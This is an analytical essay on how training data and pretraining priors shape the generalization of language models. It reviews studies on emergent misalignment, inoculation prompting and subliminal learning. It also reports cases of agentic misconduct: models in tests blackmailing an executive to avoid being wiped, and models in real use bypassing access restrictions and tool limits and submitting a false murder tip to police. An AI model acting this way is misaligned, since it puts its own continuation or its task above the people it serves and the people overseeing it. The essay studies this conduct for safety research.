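More data eventually makes the starting point irrelevant for some hypotheses, but not for those that predict the same data. Suppose a third character sabotages code but is decent in every other way, and writes insecure code with probability 0.8, just as the generally malicious character does. If the model initially assigns 1% probability to general malice and 0.1% to malice in code alone, general malice remains ten times as probable whether the model sees two examples or 6,000. Only examples from outside programming could change the ratio.

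The calculation is an analogy, and taken literally it predicts too much misalignment. An ideal reasoner with these numbers would be almost certain of malice after four examples, yet after training on 6,000 examples, Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only 6% or 20% of the time. The calculation also doesn't explain why most of the open models resisted becoming misaligned.

It does account for a stranger result, which Betley and colleagues called weird generalization. They fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that the model gave the number of US states as 38. A list of old bird names contains nothing about states, but a person who uses those names is more likely to be writing when there were 38.

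### The same answers with a different prompt

If a training example teaches through what it implies about the assistant, changing the request should change what the model learns, even when the answer stays the same. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested this on two harmless habits. They rewrote the solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these, used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. They then added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to the start of every training conversation and removed it for testing. The model trained this way answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

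They call such a sentence an inoculation prompt, and it also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the broad misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset was the insecure code. Another contained only harmless but odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". Without the added sentence, even those examples produced some misalignment, whereas examples of popular tastes did not. For the insecure code, a prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws had no such benefit. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts work better the more strongly they bring out the bad behaviour before training.

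The most telling experiment used two invented characters. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that it writes in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on the capitalized Spanish answers with "You are Bob" at the start. This now worked about as well as the explicit sentence about Spanish, which it had not done before the model learned who Bob was. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect. So what the model learned from the second dataset depended on what it had learned from the first, and the researchers controlled both. The cheese experiment showed something similar with synthetic documents.

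Some prompts still bring out the suppressed behaviour after inoculation, and inoculated models can misbehave without one, though very rarely. An innocent request doesn't always help either. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and educational insecure code on a 14-billion-parameter model. As the theory predicts, the first training step pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. But after 375 steps, contrary to the theory, the educational versions gave misaligned answers more often, 4.5% to 8.0% of the time compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary versions.

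### Can people tell what examples will teach?

A developer could accept this if the side effects were obvious to anyone who read the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using 6,575 small datasets that read much like ordinary post-training data but induce some unrelated behaviour. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

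They asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose one of eight behaviours that each would induce. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets induce several of the behaviours. A frontier language model scored 86%, but part of its lead came from often answering that a model trained on the dataset would resist being shut down, which was true of two thirds of the datasets. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and were more accurate when they felt more confident, so they were not answering carelessly.

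These datasets came from a deliberate search, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. But Ye and colleagues also report that training data on business skills made a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after release.

They built the datasets using a single small model, yet 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect in all five of the other models they tried. This seems to count against the dependence on the model, and they conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data. However, those models are all pretrained on huge amounts of human text, and a shared bias would produce the same result. Transfer was also less common for the datasets that were hardest to predict. Of those that none of three language models could identify, 53% affected all five models, compared with 84% of those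 that all three identified.

### Personas or distances

Researchers disagree about the mechanism of emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes as contested. On the persona account, bad examples strengthen a bad character that the model could already simulate. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces features of such characters to web documents about villains. On a rival account, which Nadaf calls accumulation, the misalignment becomes broad as a by-product, because training changes whatever serves the narrow task and some of what it changes also governs other behaviour.

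Nadaf's own experiments favour the persona account. Nadaf had a model process identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the differences in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In four unrelated subjects, including code, the differences lay along largely the same few directions. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

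That is strong evidence that the model already had some structure that the bad examples exploit. But it comes from one model, which had already been through post-training, so it can't show that pretraining created the structure. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have stopped the model from learning from the bad examples at all.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalization and that its extent is predictable before training. They took 822 questions that users had put to chatbots and recorded the activations each one produced in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. If *a* is the activation vector for a question and *c* is the average vector for the training prompts, the distance between them is

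*d* = 1 − cos(*a*, *c*),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. After the fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions at a small distance. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before the harmful training it was −0.07.

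The figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, so individual questions must be harder to predict. They also report the layer of the network that gave the best result. Still, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

To argue against personas, they compare harmful fine-tuning with simply instructing models to be evil. The instructed models were harmful at all distances, with an average correlation of only −0.08. In their view, fine-tuned models should show the same pattern if fine-tuning works by switching on a general evil character. But the correlation varied widely across the four instructed models, with one at −0.66 and another at +0.69. The argument also works only against the idea that fine-tuning switches the character on completely. If fine-tuning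 instead made the character more probable, especially in situations like the training data, its effect would also fade with distance.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different doubt, about how much of the reported behaviour comes from superficial features of the data. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. The difference in length therefore explains why the cure seemed to last, but it does not explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They say their findings do not imply that emergent misalignment is absent. Anyone who wrote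 those safe answers would have thought they taught prudence, but much of their effect came from their length.

The objection about coverage does not depend on which of these accounts is correct. On the persona account, what a model learns from an example depends on which characters it can already simulate. On the distance account, it depends on which situations the model already represents as similar. Even on the accumulation account, what else a change affects depends on how the model was organized beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores from a model's activations before the harmful training, without taking a position on personas. They also note that different datasets gave the same model different results, so the starting model does not fully determine the outcome.

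### Numbers that carry a preference

In all of these experiments, someone who knew the outcome could see some connection to it in the data, as with the old bird names. Cloud and colleagues found cases where even knowing the outcome doesn't reveal a connection, and called the effect subliminal learning (2025; *Nature*, 2026). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those requests and answers, then ask it about animals. The student often shares the teacher's preference, even when the researchers have filtered out every explicit reference to the animal.

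The effect is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If the two start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions a step towards imitating the teacher's output on any input moves the student closer to the teacher overall. They found no transfer between models with independent starting points. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly suggests that both models need the same internal links between a preference and slight shifts in the numbers. It also notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

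A shared starting model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and counted a trial as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. With the same starting model, 97% of trials succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In a second method, where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, a shared starting model gave no consistent advantage.

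Tang and colleagues also varied how much pretraining the student had received. With the second method, fully pretrained teachers passed their preferences to students from later in pretraining, but passed almost nothing to students from very early in pretraining. Students gained the ability to pick up a hidden preference during pretraining.

The data do contain some trace of the preference. In one family of models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. But a developer won't discover a preference for cats by reading the numbers. These experiments tested mild preferences in mostly very small models, so they don't show that a disposition to misuse passwords could spread in the same way.

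### How far an example reaches

Explicit coverage now looks less reassuring for the developer worried about Dana's password. A person can point to a training example in which an agent finds a password and asks for permission, but not to what else the example teaches. The model might learn to respect access limits, to distrust the user, or to stop whenever a task involves a login, and its earlier training affects which of these it learns. An example that explicitly covers one situation therefore also changes the implicit coverage of others.

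This weakens premise 6 of the objection, that implicit coverage is no better than writing more examples. The premise relies on written examples being dependable, but they depend on inductive bias too. That doesn't mean developers can trust implicit coverage, since emergent misalignment is a case of generalization going badly wrong.

Training examples still strongly influence behavior in cases close to them. Models trained on insecure code reliably write insecure code, including those that remain harmless in every other respect. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned on their test, whereas only two had consistently done so with code. They attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about safety and harm. The misalignment also appeared early in training, and they could not avoid it while keeping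 90% of task performance. Li, Dai and colleagues found that training also had a stronger effect on closer cases within single models. If the developer adds a hundred varied examples of agents that find passwords and ask before using them, the agent will very probably ask when it reaches Dana's message, whichever broader lesson it has drawn. It will probably ask about the door code too. The examples have much less influence on whether it opens the unconscious patient's record.

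How close a training example is to its target, however, depends partly on the model. Li, Dai and colleagues reformatted some of their training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into short computer programs that gave the same advice. Changes of this kind reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though a person would read the two versions as saying the same thing. Chat examples written for an agent that will work through files and folders may therefore be further from the target than their subject matter suggests.

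## What does a model fall back on where alignment training did not reach?

Anthropic's safety data for its Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools to call. This had been enough while people mainly used the models for conversation. But when researchers ran the new models as agents in simulated companies in 2025, some resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several ways to correct the behaviour, most of them using training data quite unlike the tests.

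### Blackmail by email

An agentic misalignment evaluation gives a model a goal and a chance to pursue it by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known scenario, the model is told to serve American interests and can read a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and is having an affair. As with Dana's password, the model comes across the opportunity by itself, without anyone asking it to do anything wrong.

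*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary of the first study, which covered 16 models. Models from every company sometimes chose acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage, though they would normally refuse harmful requests. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in as many as 96% of the tested scenarios. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reprint, a model writes that using an affair "could be considered blackmail", then adds that its shutdown would permanently end its service to American interests.

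Kutasov and colleagues measured three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models from which these were trained. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

### Three explanations

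They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have left a gap where the model reverted to its pretraining prior. They now think this last explanation, the fallback hypothesis, accounts for most of the behaviour.

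The fallback hypothesis is that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a reader of its pretraining text would expect. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that science fiction in particular shapes the continuation, because many AI characters in it behave worse than Anthropic would like Claude to. The hypothesis resembles the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which training selects among characters the model can already simulate.

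The hypothesis doesn't imply that a model will always behave badly outside its safety training. A pretraining prior contains expectations about many kinds of text, and what the model does depends on which kind the situation resembles. When an AI learns that it will be destroyed and that the person responsible is having an affair, the situation resembles a thriller. Dana's message looks more like ordinary office correspondence, in which a colleague might well borrow a password to finish a report without anyone considering it a betrayal. The model could fall back on that kind of mundane misconduct there.

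The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues that varied the AI's name. They ran Sonnet 4 through variants of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, calling the AI either Claude or another name chosen at random. Misconduct was considerably more common under the other names, though still frequent under the name Claude. Safety training had presumably taught the model how Claude behaves, and less of what it learned carried over to an AI with a different name.

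### Ten thousand near-copies

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that diagnoses damage to fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers then collected answers to these scenarios and kept only those in which the AI did not take the unethical option.

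Fine-tuning on about 10,000 such transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small effect for examples that cover the test so closely. A hundred examples of agents asking before they use a found password might therefore help Dana less than their closeness suggests. The effect may be small because the answers came from a model that already resisted most of the time, so training mostly repeated what the model was likely to do anyway.

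The researchers then had the model write its answers under an added instruction to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, which they removed before training. The model still declined the misconduct but explained at more length why it was wrong. In the fishing-boat answer, written without such an instruction, the AI dismisses sabotage in a couple of sentences. With the instruction, an AI in a similar position lists its obligations, objects that the criteria for judging it are flawed, and looks for a proper channel to raise that objection. Training on these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

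| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Near-copies, with answers that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better-reasoned answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with better-reasoned answers | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

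The reasoning in these answers is the explanation a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. They reduced misconduct further by using the opposite kind of instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing, and keeping it before the well-behaved answers during training. Unlike with an inoculation prompt, the answers here were good, so the model learned to behave well even when its instructions encouraged misconduct.

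Training on near-copies of the test produced low scores on it but did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. Kutasov and colleagues therefore regard the method as risky, because it leaves a wider problem unfixed and spoils a test that could have detected it. Anthropic had used the method on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic did not train on near-copies.

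### Advice for a power-grid engineer

The last row of the table matters most for the objection. In this dataset a user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, the user is responsible for a power grid's computer security. The grid's automated defences need human approval before they affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number. It asks what caused an earlier accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests faster approval for actions that are easy to reverse.

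No AI in these chats faces shutdown or has access to anyone's email. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best on the broad audit. Training on advice counts as control under the definition used for Dana's case, because the researchers changed an agent's conduct without giving it examples of agents.

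The result is less striking because the advice was aimed at the problem. To generate it, the researchers described the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asked a model for relevant principles from Claude's constitution. The users in the data can reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the tests present the same temptation. The chats are therefore far from the tests in form but fairly close in theme.

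The quality of the answers also mattered. In the final step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Near-copies with reasoned answers had reached 3% without this rewriting, although on about ten times as much data. So distance from the test can't fully explain the 28-fold saving in data. A large part of it came from careful editing, and nobody has reported what equally careful editing would do for the near-copies.

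### Stories, a constitution and tools that nobody uses

If the pretraining prior is at fault, changing it should help even when all later training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document training. They had a model write 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, trained a base model on the stories, and then gave it ordinary fine-tuning on general chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one that had only the fine-tuning, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

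They went on to add documents about the constitution itself, written as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and the like. Documents taught the model the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as they added more text, up to 350 million tokens. (These percentages are for blackmail alone in models with only basic fine-tuning, so we can't compare them directly with those in the table.)

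Many of the later stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated what went on in its mind. Adding about 12,000 of them reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers chose this theme because they think a model's idea of a character draws on human psychology. They admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

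To test whether an effect from early training would last, researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning on tasks designed to teach harmlessness. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage throughout, and combining the documents with reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone. But the models did not fully adopt the new character as their own. Models trained this way described Claude's beliefs differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

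For the last remedy, the researchers took reinforcement learning chats in which users make harmful requests and left the requests unchanged. They added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model could call, none of them useful for the request. Misconduct in the agent tests fell faster with these additions. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction as substantial, but the detailed account describes the improvement as small but significant, so it is best to assume a modest effect. The result suggests that part of the gap was superficial. The presence of tools may have been enough to make a situation unlike those in which the model had learned to behave.

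### Explaining the rules before giving the examples

Li and colleagues, whose cheese experiment produced two different values from one set of chats, tested the same approach on agents that face replacement. Their specification on self-preservation explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, on synthetic documents about the specification and then on short chats that followed it.

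Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% on the first model and from 54% to 7% on the second. Copies trained without the documents, only on chats that included the assistant's reasoning about the specification, still misbehaved 48% and 14% of the time. Neither the documents alone nor the chats alone came close to the result of using both.

After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times fewer chats for a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning and about 10 times fewer with it. A better prior took the place of examples, as in the Occam bound illustration with invented figures. But someone still has to produce the documents, so this reduces only the chat data needed.

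The advantage may also disappear when chats are plentiful. Li and colleagues varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, when the chats included reasoning and were most numerous, models trained without the documents caught up, and both groups approached zero misconduct. With misconduct that low, the test can no longer show a difference, so the documents might still help on a harder test. A developer who can produce enough examples with reasoning may not need to change the prior, at least to pass tests of this kind.

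A developer who writes such documents can include both reasons and detailed subrules, since each lowered overall misconduct when Li and colleagues compared specifications.

This experiment may not concern implicit coverage at all. The agent tests are out of distribution for the chats, but the specification directly discusses a model's reaction to its own termination, and the model faces replacement in the tests. Two readers of the specification would probably agree on what it requires there. If the documents count as alignment data, a rule explicitly covers the case, and the model generalizes only across form, from discussion to action. The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is a better test of implicit coverage in this respect, because Claude's constitution does not directly mention its test scenarios.

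### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Anthropic has been less cautious in public about the cause of the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival. The experiments support only the weaker claim that stories about good AIs reduced blackmail. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, just as extra lessons may improve a child's reading even if the trouble began with poor eyesight.

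The fallback hypothesis combines two claims. One is that the safety training did not reach the agent scenarios. The other is that the pretraining prior determined what happened there. A simple formula keeps them apart. Let *w* be the share of runs in which the safety-trained character governs the model's behaviour, and suppose that this character never misbehaves. Let *f* be the rate of misconduct in the remaining runs. The overall rate is then

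*r* = (1 − *w*) × *f*.

A rate of 22% could result from *w* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.55, or from *w* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.88. Halving either 1 − *w* or *f* would halve the rate, so the rate alone can't show which of them a remedy changed. The formula also doesn't show where *f* comes from, which could be science fiction or a habit of pursuing goals at any cost that the model picked up while learning to finish coding tasks.

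Most of the evidence concerns *w*. A different name moves the model further from its safety training, while unused tools and good advice seem to extend that training's reach. These findings are strong evidence of a gap in safety training, but they would be much the same if training for other abilities had supplied the behaviour that filled it.

The stories and documents are better evidence about *f*, since they came before the fine-tuning, which stayed the same. But they may also have changed *w* by changing what the model learned from the later chats. Li and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-32B suggest this. Chats with reasoning reduced its misconduct from 68% to 48%, and documents and chats together reduced it to 5%. If documents and chats each multiplied the rate by a fixed factor, documents alone would have had to reduce it to about 68 × 5/48, or 7%. The rate with documents alone was far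 above 5%, so the documents probably made the chats more effective. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives 27%, which is inconclusive. Their maker had also already post-trained these models, so the experiment provides little evidence about an untouched pretraining prior.

Kutasov and colleagues give another argument against the other two explanations. If Anthropic's own training had caused the blackmail, more of it should have made the models behave worse. Instead, reinforcement learning improved their behaviour, including in the version without constitution documents. This is evidence against the idea that the safety training had rewarded bad behaviour. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that training for other abilities had generalized badly, because the tasks in those runs were chosen to teach harmlessness. A run on coding and other work, with tests for misconduct along the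 way, would have tested that explanation better.

The gap is well supported, but the role of the pretraining prior is plausible and unproved. It would help to measure how often the base model continues these scenarios with blackmail, and to change the text used before post-training on a larger scale, as Tice and colleagues have done in pretraining and OpenAI in midtraining.

The objection's premise 4 requires that pretraining supplies most of the bias that decides uncovered cases, and these experiments show only that text like pretraining data can change it considerably. They count more heavily against premise 6, the claim that implicit coverage is no better than writing more examples. Training on ten thousand examples of the right act was less effective than training on a smaller amount of good advice about other people's problems. But while the researchers had a fair amount of control over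 the results, they had little ability to predict them. They found the effective datasets by trying many variants against the same tests, and they say they do not fully understand why some of them work.

### An invented tip about a murder

Opus 4.5 got a perfect score of 0% on Kutasov and colleagues' agentic misalignment tests, but they say this does not guarantee the same result in other situations, and they cannot rule out harmful actions that the tests miss. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable, or work equally well at other companies. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

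If a model shows no misconduct in 300 runs of a blackmail scenario, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misconduct in that scenario is below 1%. This bound holds only for more runs of that scenario, just as the Occam bound held only for more chats. The researchers also chose their training data partly by its effect on the blackmail test, so the score probably overstates how well the model behaves in untested situations. In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported other failures by agents, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

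In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

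In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task on July 18 was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page was about the murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

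According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions barred it from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions. They did not forbid submitting forms. The people who wrote the list evidently did not have false murder tips in mind, though one could argue that such a tip is destructive. These were instructions for one task and not training data, but they left the same kind of gap as the refusals did in Dana's case. A person who knew what a police tip line is for would not have needed a rule against sending it a false tip.

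Haiku 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. That training did not help predict what the model would do with a police form. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip. The published account does not show why the model submitted it. The model may have fallen back on pretraining, learned to complete tasks regardless of the consequences, or mistaken the website for part of a simulation.

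## Is it the pretraining data or the architecture that decides behaviour in new situations?

If the blackmailing models did fall back on something from before post-training, they may have continued the scenario as similar text in their pretraining data does, or done what networks with their architecture tend to do when trained on almost any corpus. Premise 4 of the objection attributes such behaviour mostly to pretraining and otherwise to the architecture. The distinction matters to developers because they can write new documents for midtraining but are unlikely to redesign a network to make it ask before logging in.

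Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining data and architecture by training different architectures on the same text, then one architecture on different texts, and comparing how the networks behave in new situations. They also need to repeat the same training while changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If these repeated runs differ as much as two architectures do, a single comparison of architectures shows very little.

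### A precedent from image models

Image recognition researchers faced this problem with CLIP, a family of models trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On ImageNet, the standard test, a model names the object in a photograph. Researchers collected a second set of photographs, ImageNetV2, in nearly the same way. Most models scored about 12 percentage points lower on the second set, but CLIP models scored only 6 points lower.

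Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, the use of captions in training, the use of language at test time, and the training objective. CLIP's makers had already found that architecture did not explain the difference. Since better models tend to do better on both tests, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

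ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

Here acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β gives an ordinary model's accuracy on the new pictures when its ImageNet accuracy is the same as *f*'s.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" compares two models trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures, one with the pictures' original captions, which were recovered for the study, and the other with category labels. Training on captions did not improve robustness. The gains came from a more diverse set of pictures, and the other factors tested contributed little or nothing.

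### Same text, different networks

For language models, the usual measure is loss. A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and about 0.69 for a probability of one half. A loss-to-loss scaling law relates a model's average loss on one body of text to its average loss on another, such as the correct answers to exam questions. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of one architecture on six datasets and found that a simple curve describes this relation:

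*L*₂ ≈ *K* × (*L*₁ − *E*₁)^κ + *E*₂.

*L*₁ is the loss on the pretraining text and *L*₂ is the loss on the test. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest losses models could reach on each with unlimited size and unlimited text from the same corpus. The researchers fit *K* and κ to the results. The curve depends on the corpus. For example, when the pretraining text contained little or no code, getting better at English brought smaller and smaller gains on code.

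In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked what else affects the curve relating training loss to test loss. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They changed one thing at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve or on a new one. A model on the old curve has the same test loss as earlier models at the same training loss.

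Changing the pretraining corpus shifted the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, shifted it only a little. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and the training method's settings had almost no effect.

The result for architecture is surprising because the designs are so different. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, in which a mechanism called attention gives the network direct access to every earlier token. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size and updates it token by token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared versions with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens:

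| Pretraining corpus | Average test loss, Llama | Average test loss, Mamba | Loss on exam questions (MMLU), Llama | Loss on exam questions (MMLU), Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| The Pile UC (mixed sources) | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 | 5.33 | 5.04 |

Within a row, the averages differ by at most 0.16. Changing the corpus while keeping the architecture changes them by as much as 0.87.

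The finding about training methods is weaker than it sounds. The researchers set out to compare two optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters, but runs with one of them generally failed to converge, so they could compare only different settings of the other. Some published models also did not fit the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, a small design choice in which the network uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but they have not tested this.

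*LLMs on the Line* measures prediction loss and, through it, performance on tasks, but not values. Its tests cover common sense and exam knowledge, and none shows what a model would do with a colleague's password. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two models are identical except at the token that commits the office agent either to asking for permission or to logging in as Dana. One asks with 90% probability and the other with 10%. Their losses on that token differ by ln 9, about 2.2. If one token in a million is of this kind, their average losses differ by 0.0000022. The gap of 0.16 between Llama and Mamba, which is considered small, is about 70,000 times larger. Two models could therefore be at the same point on the same curve and do opposite things in Dana's case.

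Averages also lose information about ordinary skills. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast language models' accuracy on 66 tasks. Its forecasts were more accurate when it used the losses on individual tokens instead of only their average. Standard formulas that predict accuracy from average loss made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families, including a non-transformer, than on repeat runs of familiar models. This difference does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the unfamiliar models also differed in training data and size.

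### Equal scores, different rules

Models with the same architecture, trained on the same text, can perform similarly on average but differ on a particular kind of case. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took the same pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned it 100 times on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small output layer that the task required.

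All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. As with the refusals in Dana's case, at least two rules fitted the training examples reasonably well. A model could pay attention to who did what, or it could answer yes whenever the two sentences shared their words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that runs that used syntax and runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins. This roughly means that moving the parameters from one solution to the other passes through settings that do the original task worse.

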